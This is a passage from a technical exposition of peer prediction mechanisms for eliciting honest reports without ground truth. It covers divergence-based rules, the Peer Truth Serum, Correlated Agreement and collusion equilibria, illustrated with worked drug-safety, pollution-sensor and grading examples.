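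### Signals on a continuous scale

Pollution sensors measure on a continuous scale, so two readings almost never match exactly, and a rule based on matching labels would never penalise anyone. Radanovic and Faltings solve this by counting two readings as a match if they are close enough, and choosing at random how close they must be.

For each respondent, the centre draws a width δ uniformly between 0 and 1, after she has reported. It places an interval of this width around her label x_i, so that the label is at the centre. Her score is

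−1 if x_j is in the interval and D(y_i‖y_j) > δΘ, and 0 otherwise, plus R(y_i, x_j).

The prediction is now a probability density, and R is a strictly proper score for densities, such as the logarithm of the density at the peer's reading. The allowed divergence shrinks as the interval narrows, because people with closer readings should make more similar predictions.

Honest respondents are safe if Θ is large enough that, for every interval width δ, any two readings in the same interval lead to posteriors at most δΘ apart. When the divergence varies smoothly, Θ can safely be set to the maximum rate at which the divergence grows as the readings move up to half a unit apart.

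The random width makes every lie risky. Suppose someone observes s, reports a different x, and predicts honestly. If the centre draws a narrow enough interval, the interval excludes s and contains only readings whose posteriors differ from hers by at least some fixed amount. If the interval is narrower still, δΘ is smaller than that amount, and she is penalised whenever a peer's reading falls inside. Both events have a positive probability. With a fixed width, she could misreport her reading slightly without risk.

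Radanovic and Faltings work out the threshold for normally distributed readings. Suppose the true pollution level has a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and each sensor adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. After a reading of x, the owner's prediction for a peer's reading is also normal, with mean

(σ²μ₀ + σ₀²x)/(σ₀² + σ²)

and a variance that does not depend on x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions that follow readings x and z is

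D = k(x − z)²/(2σ²), where k = σ₀⁴/[(σ₀² + σ²)(2σ₀² + σ²)].

Its steepest slope within half a unit is k/(2σ²), so any Θ at least this large keeps honest owners safe.

For example, let the prior mean be 30 micrograms per cubic metre, with σ₀ = 10 and σ = 2. An owner whose sensor reads 36 expects a peer's reading to have a mean of 35.8 and a standard deviation of 2.8, so she reports only 36, 35.8 and 2.8. Here k is 0.471 and the safe threshold is 0.471/8 = 0.059. Because k is always below one half, the centre can find a safe value without knowing σ₀ by using 1/(4σ²), which is 0.0625 here. It only has to avoid overestimating σ. If it knows that no sensor on the market is more accurate than a certain model, it can use that model's error.

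A threshold that is too high never harms honest owners, but it greatly reduces the expected penalty for lying. Suppose the owner whose sensor reads 36 reports 35 and predicts honestly. With Θ = 0.059, she expects a penalty of about 0.05. If the centre makes the threshold ten times as high as a precaution, her expected penalty falls below 0.001.

The slope formula is more conservative than necessary. An honest peer inside the interval is at most δ/2 away, so the divergence is at most kδ²/(8σ²), and a threshold of k/(8σ²) = 0.015 would protect everyone. With that value, the lie lowers the score by about 0.07.

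A large lie can lower the expected score less than a small one, since the penalty applies only when a peer's reading is near the false reading. If the owner reports 30 instead of 36, few peers will have readings close to 30, and she expects to lose only 0.009 with Θ = 0.059.

A version with a third respondent does much better in this example. In the form Radanovic gives, it penalises the owner if her label is closer to j's than to k's but her prediction is closer to k's. The rule needs no interval or threshold, and it works if the divergence between two people's predictions always grows with the distance between their readings, as it does in the normal case. The expected penalty is now 0.26 for reporting 30 instead of 36, and 0.08 for reporting 35, because the centre can use almost any pair of peers to test the report.

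Radanovic tested this version in a simulation based on measurements of ultrafine particles in Zurich, taken at about 200 locations, mostly along tram lines. Ten simulated sensors reported over eleven months. One sensor at a time followed one of five strategies while the others reported honestly, and Radanovic repeated the process 50 times.

| Strategy | Divergence-based rule | Output agreement | Two-label rule |
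|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.869 | 4.114 | 15.950 |
| Move the reading 2,000 towards 15,000 | 7.389 | 4.378 | 15.130 |
| Always report 7,500 | 7.075 | 0.340 | 18.087 |
| Report at random from the prior | 6.773 | 3.176 | 15.103 |
| Always report 22,500 | 6.145 | 0.794 | 10.717 |

Each column shows the average total payment on its own scale, so payments can be compared only within a column. The divergence-based rule paid the most to honest sensors. Output agreement, which here paid sensors whose readings were within 2,000 of each other, favoured sensors that moved their readings towards the middle of the data. The two-label rule of Witkowski and Parkes, for which Radanovic reduced each reading to "above 15,000" or "below 15,000", paid the most to sensors that always reported a low value.

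In all five strategies, the sensors stated their predictions honestly, so the simulation did not test a sensor that changes its reading and its prediction together. That is the easiest way to lie in the drug example.

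## When respondents hold different beliefs, 2014 to 2017

The divergence-based rule assumes a common prior, which real experts may not share. One may have read a worrying animal study, while another trusts the manufacturer. Radanovic and Faltings's condition on Θ allows small differences between priors, as long as the threshold can still separate predictions based on the same signal from those based on different signals.

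Suppose one expert starts out 45 per cent sure that the drug is safe and her colleague starts out 55 per cent sure. If both find mixed evidence, their predictions are 0.0039 apart, the largest distance for any shared signal. If she finds favourable evidence and he finds mixed evidence, their predictions are 0.0103 apart, the smallest distance for different signals. Any threshold between these two numbers separates shared signals from different ones. If the priors are 40 and 60 per cent instead, the two distances become 0.0155 and 0.0025, and no threshold can separate them. Separation becomes impossible when the priors reach about 43.3 and 56.7 per cent.

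Tolerating disagreement also weakens the incentive to report truthfully. With priors of 45 and 55 per cent and a threshold of 0.004, the first expert can report favourable evidence as mixed and move her prediction just close enough to her colleague's to avoid the penalty. This lowers her score by 0.0015 on average, compared with 0.023 when everyone shares an even prior and the threshold is zero.

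### Why continuous readings leave no room for disagreement

The sensor owner in the previous section expected a pollution level of about 30, with a standard deviation of 10. Her sensor had an error of 2 and read 36, so she predicted that a peer's reading would have a mean of 35.8 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Now consider a second owner with an identical sensor who expected a level of about 55, and whose sensor reads 35. By the same formula, the mean of his prediction is

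(4 × 55 + 100 × 35)/104 = 35.8.

The standard deviation doesn't depend on the reading or the prior mean, so it is also 2.8. The two owners therefore make identical predictions even though their readings differ.

Suppose the centre scores both of them against the same honest peer. Because their beliefs are identical, any given report has the same expected payment for both, as it did for the residents of the two towns in Jurca and Faltings's proof. Reporting 36 therefore cannot be the only best choice for one while reporting 35 is the only best choice for the other. Asking for predictions does not help, because their honest predictions are also the same. Radanovic and Faltings conclude that no payment based on a label and a prediction can make honesty a strict equilibrium when respondents have normal priors with different means.

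The argument works for any difference in prior means because a continuous scale always contains a reading that offsets it. Two owners make the same prediction when their readings differ by σ²/σ₀² times the difference between their prior means, in the opposite direction. With these accurate sensors, a 25-microgram difference in prior means offsets a 1-microgram difference in readings. If the sensors' error were as large as the prior standard deviation, a 1-microgram difference in prior means would offset the same difference in readings. The theorem rules out exact honesty, but a centre with good sensors may accept the small errors that remain.

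Small disagreements do no harm when labels are discrete, because there are gaps between the labels, but large disagreements still do. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012) gives an example with the same product it uses to illustrate its two-label rule. A buyer who was 70 per cent sure that the product was good, and then has a bad experience, thinks the next buyer will be satisfied with probability 0.34. A buyer who was only 6 per cent sure, and then has a good experience, arrives at the same probability, so no payment can make both report honestly.

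One solution is to ask each buyer for a prediction both before and after she has seen the product. For example, a woman orders a camera and says that another buyer will be satisfied with probability 0.59. The camera disappoints her, and she lowers this to 0.34. Because her probability went down, the centre records a bad experience for her. It infers another buyer's experience in the same way and scores both of her predictions against it. Under the two-label quadratic rule, she earns 1.54 in total if the other buyer was also disappointed and 1.40 if not. Both predictions receive a strictly proper score, and the centre uses her inferred experience only to score other people, so she has no reason to distort it. The buyers don't need to know anything about one another's priors.

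The method works only with two labels, where the direction of the change is enough to identify the signal. The centre must also reach people before they observe anything. A travel site could do this when a customer books, and a journal could do it when a reviewer has seen only a paper's abstract.

Witkowski and Parkes also give a version in which the second report is a label. The centre shifts the first prediction up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the label, and scores the result. Because the first prediction now affects the pay for the label, a buyer would do best to move it towards one half. The centre makes that adjustment for her, so she can state her true prior. To choose the size of the shift, the centre must know the smallest effect an experience could have on anyone's beliefs.

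Another way to handle differing beliefs is to use a large enough pool of respondents. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) studies a rule, meant for language models, in which separate forecasters predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer is shown earns the resulting improvement in the forecasters' logarithmic score. If all the priors are drawn independently from one population and differ by a bounded amount, honesty becomes an approximate equilibrium as the pool grows, because a lie tailored to one forecaster's beliefs has little effect on the average over many.

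The theorem's guarantee requires many participants and forecasters. If there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's bounds equal 1, the centre needs about 1,470 of each to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. Lowering that limit to 0.01 requires about 18,000 of each.

### When one person's "good" is another person's "bad"

In the work described so far, respondents hold different beliefs about the world but form their opinions in the same way. Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, also consider respondents who form their opinions differently, and prove that no rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium for all of them.

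Suppose half of all new films have wide appeal. A typical viewer likes a film with probability 0.8 if it has wide appeal and 0.3 if it does not. A contrarian viewer, who knows that her taste is unusual, dislikes a film with those same probabilities. A typical viewer who liked a film is 73 per cent sure that it has wide appeal, and expects another typical viewer to like it with probability 0.664. A contrarian who disliked the film has the same beliefs. If the centre scores both against typical viewers, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so "good" cannot be the only best report for the typical viewer while "bad" is the only best report for the contrarian.

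Asking about more films does not help. A contrarian who swaps all her labels produces reports that look exactly like those of an honest typical viewer. A rule that pays a typical viewer more for honesty than for swapping therefore pays the contrarian more for swapping.

The proof sketched by Radanovic and Faltings uses two people with the same taste and opposite beliefs about everyone else's taste, and it assumes that the payments treat the two labels alike. The version with the contrarian does not need that assumption. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) presents the result as one about rules that ask only for labels, but the result also covers rules that ask for predictions, because the two viewers would also make the same honest prediction.

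Radanovic and Faltings therefore aim for *consistent* reporting. A respondent is consistent if she always gives the same label for the same signal and different labels for different signals. Honesty is consistent, and so is swapping "good" and "bad" every time. Their rule adapts the divergence-based one by comparing a respondent's reports with her own reports on other objects:

1. The centre shows her one object after another. She never knows whether the current one is the last.
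2. For each object, she gives a label and predicts the labels of others who rated it.
3. The centre scores each prediction against the label of a random peer, using a quadratic rule that runs from 0 to 1.
4. At the end, the centre looks at every pair of objects to which she gave the same label and finds the largest divergence between her predictions.
5. It draws a random threshold between 0 and 1. She receives a bonus of 1 unless that divergence exceeds the threshold.

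If the peers are honest, a consistent respondent who predicts honestly always gets the bonus, because equal labels then come with equal predictions. She also gets the highest expected prediction score, so no other strategy does better. If she gives two different signals the same label, she either risks losing the bonus or must distort her predictions.

For example, the contrarian predicts 0.664 for a film she disliked and 0.411 for one she liked. If she calls both "good" and predicts honestly, the divergence is 0.064, which is also the probability that she loses the bonus when the threshold is drawn uniformly. She could reduce her total expected loss to 0.021 by moving each prediction a third of the way towards the other.

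Respondents aren't told the number of objects because someone who recognised the last one could sometimes mislabel it without penalty. If all the earlier objects had the same signal and the last one had a new signal, any unused label would do equally well. Careless peers weaken the incentive but don't remove it. If half of them answer at random, the contrarian's two predictions move closer together, and the divergence between them falls from 0.064 to 0.016.

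Honesty is only a weak equilibrium under this rule, since a respondent who swaps her labels throughout earns just as much. Radanovic and Faltings expect people to be honest anyway, because any other mapping takes coordination and brings no benefit. That is plausible for a bored reviewer but less so for one who wants to damage a rival's film, since she can misreport systematically without earning less.

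Agarwal and colleagues also use reports on many tasks, but they ask only for labels. Their method groups respondents into clusters by how they report, then learns how the labels of one cluster correspond to those of another. Among students grading one another's essays, for instance, some might use only the grades A and E, and others might reverse good and bad grades. The centre could then reward an A from the first group when an accurate grader gives the same essay a B or a contrarian gives it an E. The guarantee is approximate, because other strategies, even coordinated ones, may be rewarded at most slightly more than honesty. The size of that possible gain depends on how alike the people in each cluster are. In eight real datasets, a small number of clusters was enough to keep the resulting error small.

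### Rebuilding the quadratic score from similar questions

A strict incentive becomes possible again if respondents react to the world in the same way and differ only in their beliefs. Radanovic and Faltings (2015) achieve this with labels alone, using reports on similar objects in place of a known prior.

Suppose the regulator has many drugs to assess from the same pool, and several experts examine each one. The probabilities of the three kinds of evidence depend only on whether a drug is safe, and are the same for every expert. The experts may disagree about what those probabilities are and about how many drugs are safe.

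An expert reports label a for one drug, and a peer reports label b for the same drug. The regulator then does the following.

1. From each drug that the expert did not examine, he draws one report at random.
2. If any possible label appears fewer than twice among these reports, he pays her nothing.
3. Otherwise he picks two drugs whose drawn report was a. For each of them, he draws a second report, from a different expert. Call these labels c and d.
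4. He pays her ½, plus 1 if c matches b, minus ½ if c matches d.

To see why this works, consider what the expert believes about c. Somebody else has examined that drug and reported a. If everyone else is honest, her probabilities for a second report on it are her own posterior after signal a, which is q_a. The same is true of d, and the two drugs are independent. So c matches b with probability q_a(b), and c matches d with probability Σ q_a(z)². If π is the probability that the regulator gets past step 2, her expected payment when the peer reports b is

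π [½ + q_a(b) − ½ Σ q_a(z)²].

The expression in brackets is the quadratic score of the prediction q_a when the outcome is b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest of the proof is the same as for the original peer-prediction method. An expert with signal s believes that b follows q_s, so by stochastic relevance her unique best label is s.

The regulator never calculates q_a. The second reports on the other drugs occur with the right frequencies, and each expert expects those frequencies to match her own beliefs, whatever they are. Under the original method, the regulator's table assumed even odds, so an expert whose prior for safety was above 0.63 would report mixed evidence as favourable, but she has no reason to do so here.

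Step 2 requires every label to appear twice, although the regulator needs only two drugs with the label a. This requirement makes the expert's chance of being paid independent of her report. If the regulator paid whenever he found those two drugs, she could increase her chance by reporting a common label.

For the same reason, the number of other objects must be at least twice the number of labels, or π would be zero. Radanovic and Faltings point out that this requirement is easy to meet on a site like Amazon, where a five-star scale requires ten other products. The theorem holds at this minimum, but π can be very small. With ten products and five equally common ratings, every rating appears twice only 1.2 per cent of the time. The regulator would pay an expert about 10 per cent of the time with six other drugs, and about 97 per cent of the time with twenty.

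The payments are also noisy. They range from 0 to 1.5 depending on which labels happen to match, while an expert who reports favourable evidence as mixed loses only 0.011 on average, even with twenty other drugs. An expert who cares only about expected pay still has a reason to report truthfully, but she would need to answer a great many questions before she noticed the loss.

The method depends on experts being alike. If the drawn reports came from contrarians, a "favourable" report on another drug would not mean what the expert means by "favourable", and q_a would be the wrong distribution.

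### The Peer Truth Serum

The Peer Truth Serum, which rewards a match on label x with 1/P(x), lets people react to the same evidence with different degrees of confidence, although Faltings and colleagues still assume a common prior. Two experts with favourable evidence might then make quite different predictions, and the divergence-based rule would penalise them for it. The Peer Truth Serum avoids this problem because it does not collect predictions. It only requires each expert's evidence to raise the probability of her own label by a larger factor than that of any other label.

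The centre sets P to the frequencies of the labels it has received so far, which it publishes and updates after each round. A person who knows only these frequencies expects to earn P(x) × 1/P(x) = 1 from any label x, so guessing a rare label pays no better than guessing a common one. Faltings and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind must have that property, because some respondents learn so little that their posteriors barely differ from the published frequencies. If one label paid more at those frequencies, these respondents would report it whatever they saw. With three or more labels, the payment for a match must therefore be proportional to 1/P(x), apart from an added amount that doesn't depend on the respondent's own label.

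The published frequencies do not have to equal the prior exactly. Take an observation o, and divide the factor by which it raises the probability of its own label by the factor for the next-best label. Subtract 1 and call the result δ(o). Honesty is an equilibrium if every published frequency is within a proportion ρ of the prior, where

ρ < δ(o)/(2 + δ(o)) for every o.

In one of their examples, three labels each have a prior probability of one third. Observing a label raises its probability to 0.5 and leaves the next most likely label at 0.3 or less. Then δ is 0.67 and ρ can be up to 0.25, so the incentive to be honest remains if each published frequency is between 0.25 and 0.42.

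When the published frequencies are further off, people may lie, but only by reporting labels that those frequencies understate. Such lies can correct the tally, as in the opinion-poll scheme of Jurca and Faltings, but they often go further. Once some people switch to an understated label, it becomes more likely to match another person's report, and soon everyone reports it without looking at the evidence. This continues until the label's published share catches up.

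The correction works only if people's prior is at least as close to the truth as the published figures are. With three or more labels, people must also share the same prior. Otherwise, a pattern described by Faltings and colleagues can arise. People who observe x always report x, those who observe y report x whenever the published share of y is too high, and those who observe z report y whenever that share is too low. The share of y then fluctuates around its true value, while x stays too common and z too rare indefinitely. This cannot happen with two labels, and priors may then differ.

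*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) removes the need for a common prior by taking label frequencies from many similar tasks. To score a worker, the centre calculates R(x), the frequency of each label x across all the tasks, leaving out her own report. If her label x matches that of a peer on the same task, she earns 1/R(x) − 1. If not, she loses 1. As before, the centre can scale these amounts to compensate her for her effort.

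In their example, workers have given 40 answers to 10 tasks: 20 are a, 12 are b, 4 are c and 4 are d. Another worker studies a task and concludes that the answer is a. She thinks a peer will answer a, b, c or d with probabilities 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Her expected pay for each label is as follows.

| Label reported | Probability of a match | Frequency across tasks | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
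| a | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

A worker who does not look at the task has an expected pay of zero for any label, because her chance of a match equals the label's overall frequency. The incentive to be honest remains even when many of the other workers are careless. If only 10 per cent of the others are honest and the rest answer at random, choosing label *a* 30 per cent of the time, an honest report of *a* still has an expected pay of 0.08.

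Each worker needs only her own beliefs to decide what to report, so workers may have different priors and posteriors, and a worker may consider herself more accurate than her peers. If there are many tasks and she thinks her peers are honest, she takes R(x) to be the prior probability Pr(x). Honesty is then strictly best under the same condition as for the original Peer Truth Serum.

With few tasks, a rare label may not occur in anyone else's reports, which would mean dividing by zero. A more robust version draws one report from each task and pays nothing if the worker's label is missing from the sample. This makes rare labels less rewarding, so the condition has to be stricter. Let a label's gain be the factor by which the worker's observation raises its probability, minus 1. With n tasks, the gain of any false label must stay below that of the true label x multiplied by

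[1 − (1 − Pr(x))ⁿ⁻¹] / [1 − Pr(x)ⁿ⁻¹].

For a label with a prior probability of 0.1, this limit is 61 per cent with ten tasks and 95 per cent with thirty.

Adding more tasks does not fix the problem in the drug example. If the regulator collects honest reports on many similar drugs, half of them safe, the frequency of each label approaches its prior probability. The earlier calculation used those probabilities as weights, and it showed that an expert with mixed evidence expects a higher score from reporting "favourable" than from reporting honestly (1.13 versus 1.04, before the centre subtracts 1).

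If every expert with mixed evidence reports "favourable", the frequency of favourable reports rises to 0.55, and each of these experts expects a score of 0.60/0.55 = 1.09 for "favourable" and 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 for "unfavourable". None of them gains by going back to "mixed", because no peer would match it, so the regulator receives only two of the three labels. The 2015 mechanism would keep all three labels distinct, because stochastic relevance is enough to separate them, but it would also require all experts to be equally accurate.

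## Equilibria that pay more than honesty, and experiments with people

The divergence-based rule makes honesty the best reply to honest peers, which protects the regulator against an expert who lies alone but not against experts who change their reports together. If all ten experts write "favourable" and predict it with certainty, each earns 2, compared with about 1.38 for honesty, just as when the regulator paid for predictions alone. They incur no penalty because their predictions are identical. Unlike honest experts, they don't have to read the file, and they receive the whole $3,000 budget from the earlier example, or $300 each. Honest experts would receive about $238 each.

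This arrangement is an equilibrium because no expert gains by leaving it. An expert who changes her prediction loses money. The equilibrium is not strict, because an expert who changes only her label still earns 2, although she lowers the pay of any colleague whom the centre scores against her. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the two-label rule of Witkowski and Parkes has the same weakness, since people who always give the same report earn the maximum.

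Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call such equilibria an "Achilles heel" of peer prediction. They cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that some rules cannot avoid them. The proof covers rules that ask two people one question, offer two labels and collect no predictions, like the pollster's yes-or-no question earlier. For honesty to be best, the expected gain from saying yes instead of no must be positive for people whose true answer is yes and negative for people whose true answer is no. People whose true answer is yes also think the peer is more likely to say yes. The gain changes linearly with that probability, so it must also be positive when the peer is certain to say yes and negative when the peer is certain to say no. Matching is therefore always best when the peer's answer is certain, so the largest of the four possible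 payments must go to a matching pair. If everyone gives that pair's answer, everyone always gets the largest payment, while honest people sometimes get less.

### Why swapping labels pays the same

Suppose the experts all read the file carefully but always report favourable evidence as "unfavourable" and unfavourable evidence as "favourable", and also swap the two probabilities in their predictions. The quadratic score and the squared distance treat all labels alike, so each expert earns exactly what she would if everyone were honest. The swap is also a strict equilibrium.

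*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* proves that no rule can fully prevent this if the centre does not know the prior. As with the contrarian film viewer, swapped reports look exactly like honest reports from a population in which the probabilities of favourable and unfavourable evidence are reversed. A rule that pays more for honesty in one population therefore pays more for swapping in the other.

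A centre that knows the prior can distinguish honest experts from experts who swap the labels. Under the payment table for the method of Miller and colleagues, honest experts are paid 1.385 on average, and experts who swap the labels are paid 1.355.

Kong and Schoenebeck think relabelling is unlikely to be a problem, because it is risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth. Many designers therefore aim for a *strongly truthful* rule, which pays strictly more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium except a relabelling.

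### Comparing answers to several questions

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that asking each respondent several similar questions is one way to manage without a known prior. Asking several questions also helps against collusion, because the centre can check whether two people agree more often about the same object than about different ones.

Dasgupta and Ghosh use this idea for questions with two labels. Suppose workers decide whether images are acceptable for a website. A worker judges images A and B, and her peer judges images A and C. The worker earns 1 if their labels for A match, and loses 1 if her label for B matches the peer's label for C. Nobody knows beforehand which images will be used for which comparison.

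If either person labels images without looking, a match on the same image is no more likely than a match on different ones, so the expected payment is zero. If both look, and each is right with probability p, the expected payment per image is

2(2p − 1)² × Pr(acceptable) × Pr(unacceptable).

(The paper's formula omits the 2.) Workers who are right 80 per cent of the time earn 0.18 points if half the images are acceptable, but only 0.007 if 99 per cent are. A site with few bad images would have to pay about 25 times as much per point to give workers the same reason to look.

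Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making the effort and telling the truth is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anybody more. Workers may differ in ability and treat different images differently. The proof assumes that the images come from one population, and that a worker who makes the effort is right at least half the time. If each image has some chance, however small, of going to a reviewer who is sure to be careful and honest, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The centre does not need to know who that reviewer is.

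With more labels, the rule can encourage people to merge some of them. Suppose the regulator has many similar drugs to assess, half of them safe. The table shows how much more often two honest experts report each pair of labels for the same drug than for different drugs.

| | Peer says favourable | Peer says mixed | Peer says unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says favourable | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | −0.0500 |
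| Expert says mixed | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | −0.0125 |
| Expert says unfavourable | −0.0500 | −0.0125 | 0.0625 |

If the regulator rewards only exact matches, honest experts earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.105. If they all write "favourable" for both favourable and mixed evidence, they also collect the two entries of 0.0100 and earn 0.125.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that the rule is strongly truthful if every entry off the diagonal is negative, meaning that seeing one label makes every other label less likely for a peer. That is plausible for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but less so for grades, because seeing a grade of two also makes a three more likely. They checked the condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met it, and none with more grades did.

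Their alternative, the *Correlated Agreement* rule, counts two labels as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. Honest experts then earn the sum of all the positive entries, 0.125. No reporting strategy can earn more, because each entry counts at most once. An expert who ignores the evidence earns zero, since every row and column of the table adds up to zero. The rule needs only two people and three tasks. The centre has to know the signs of the entries in the table. With many tasks it can estimate them from the reports, but the guarantee is then approximate.

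Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. It is weaker than strong truthfulness because other strategies that use the evidence may tie with honesty. In the drug example, experts who merge "favourable" and "mixed" still earn 0.125. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that the rule makes honesty strictly best if no two rows or columns have the same pattern of signs. In the drug example, the first two rows have the same pattern. Some rows also match whenever there are two states and at least three labels, each more common in one state than in the other, because labels that favour the same state have the same signs. On Shnayder and colleagues' five-point scale for essays, each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, so all five patterns differ.

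The square-root rule in Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, does distinguish between the experts' three labels. It pays for exact matches but divides the payment by the square root of how often two people agree on that label across all tasks. In the drug example, these square roots are 0.361 for favourable, 0.255 for mixed and 0.515 for unfavourable. An expert with honest peers expects the following payments.

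| Evidence found | Reports favourable | Reports mixed | Reports unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Mixed | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| Unfavourable | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

The honest label has the highest payment in every row, unlike under the 2013 rule or the Peer Truth Serum with the prior as its weights. To see why, write P(s, a) for the probability that two people looking at the same drug have signals s and a. In the standard model, this is the average of f(s | z) f(a | z) over the states, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √(P(s, s) P(a, a)). Someone with signal s who reports a therefore expects

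P(s, a) / [Pr(s) √P(a, a)] ≤ √P(s, s) / Pr(s),

and the right-hand side is what she expects for honesty. The two sides are equal only if the signals have the same likelihood ratio in every state, which is exactly when stochastic relevance fails. Scaled to add up to 1, the three square roots are also almost identical to the weights (0.32, 0.23, 0.45) that rescued the Peer Truth Serum earlier.

Honest experts score 1.13 on average under this rule, and experts who ignore the evidence average at most 1. Kamble and colleagues' rule requires many tasks in total, but each person may do just one. They compare honesty only with equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, and their guarantee is approximate, with an error that shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

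### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why rules like these work. Suppose the centre could pay each person the mutual information between her labels and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Lying, guessing and merging labels are all ways of processing the signal she received, and processing a signal cannot increase this information. Honesty therefore earns at least as much as any other strategy whatever the peers do, which is a stronger property than equilibrium. If the peers ignore the evidence, all strategies earn zero.

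Mutual information has several versions. One adds up the absolute values in the table above, and half of that sum is 0.125, the same as the payment for honesty under Correlated Agreement. This version cannot detect the merging of "favourable" and "mixed", but Shannon's version, which uses logarithms, can. Under Shannon's version, honest experts earn 0.041, an expert who merges the two labels while her peers are honest earns 0.036, and if everyone merges them, each earns 0.032.

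*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* assumes infinitely many questions, so that the centre can see how often each pair of labels occurs. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, describes rules that need only a few. One pays an estimate of the squared determinant of the table of joint probabilities. Misreporting multiplies this table by a matrix of reporting probabilities, whose determinant lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot increase the squared determinant. With three labels, six questions are enough for an unbiased estimate.

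In the drug example, the determinant is zero because there are only two states, so the three-by-three matrix of joint probabilities has rank at most two. Honest experts would therefore earn nothing on average. The regulator could use the rule only by reducing the form to two labels. Kong also assumes that each person uses the same strategy for every question.

All these multi-question rules treat the questions as interchangeable, but respondents may know that they differ. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) gives the example of a reviewer who likes a paper but knows that its topic is generally unpopular. The centre has learned how reviewers' opinions correlate across all topics, so its guess about her colleague's opinion is worse than her own, and she may have a reason to lie.

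### One question and three respondents

The Bayesian Truth Serum can already make collusion on a single question earn less than honesty if the group is very large. When everyone gives the same label and predicts it with certainty, that label is no more common than predicted, so the information score is zero. Honest drug experts have an average information score of 0.111, and by Kong and Schoenebeck's argument no other equilibrium can have a higher average. But if the information and prediction scores have equal weight, the payments add up to zero whatever people do, so honest experts earn no more as a group than colluding ones. For honest experts to earn more, the centre must give the information score more weight.

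Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism is strongly truthful with three people. The centre makes one of them the forecaster and randomly assigns the other two the roles of source and target.

1. The source and the target each report a label, without knowing which of them is which.
2. The forecaster predicts the target's label.
3. The centre shows the forecaster the source's label, and she predicts the target's label again.
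4. The forecaster earns the logarithmic scores of both predictions. The source earns the score of the second prediction minus three times the score of the first. The target earns nothing.

Suppose the forecaster found mixed evidence and the target reports "unfavourable". The forecaster first gave that label a probability of 0.40. He raises it to 0.55 if the source also reports "unfavourable" and lowers it to 0.26 if she reports "favourable". The source therefore does best, on average, by reporting what she saw. Subtracting the first prediction's score does not change her incentives, because she cannot affect that prediction, but it makes the three payments add up to twice the improvement in the forecast. This averages 0.051 for honest drug experts and is zero if the labels don't depend on the evidence.

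A second version of the rule pays the target for the improvement instead, but it works only with the logarithmic score. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with the quadratic score in which the target expects to earn 0.088 by reporting honestly and 0.099 by reporting one of the three signals as another.

The three people must share a prior, but the centre need not know it, and they may differ in what they notice. In the paper's example, three friends watch a political debate and each judges the speakers by different qualities. Instead of ordinary stochastic relevance, the rule needs a different condition. For any two signals the source might have, the forecaster must be able to hold some signal that makes them lead to different predictions about the target. The card game from earlier meets this condition, because two cards together reveal the third. (The theorem also requires every combination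 of signals to be possible, so the dealer would have to make an occasional mistake.)

Asking for a second prediction takes time, so Schoenebeck and Yu also give a one-round version. The centre asks the forecaster what she would predict if the source had reported a particular label, and scores her answer only if the source did report that label.

### When a cheap cue pays better than the evidence

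The guarantees for strongly truthful rules assume that each person has only one thing to report about each object. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this assumption is often false. A student who grades an essay can judge its quality by reading it, which takes effort, but can see its length at a glance. Length may have nothing to do with quality, but all the graders see the same length.

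Grading by length defeats the comparison across questions, because graders who do it agree about the same essay but give different grades to long and short essays. Suppose half the essays are good, half are long, and careful graders are right 80 per cent of the time. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, careful graders earn 0.18 per essay. Graders who call every long essay good and every short one bad always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.50 without reading anything. If everyone else grades by length, a student who grades by quality earns zero.

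Gao and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only reports, without knowledge of the prior, has this problem in some settings. The reason is similar to the one for swapped labels. Quality and length both give graders correlated signals, and the rule has no way to tell from the reports which one the centre wants. If graders earn more by reporting one of them, the rule fails whenever the centre wants the other.

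Their remedy is to check some reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. A student who grades an essay that the assistant also graded gets a larger reward for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. Since a student's reward no longer depends on other students, honesty can be her best strategy whatever they do. Gao and colleagues report that a system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

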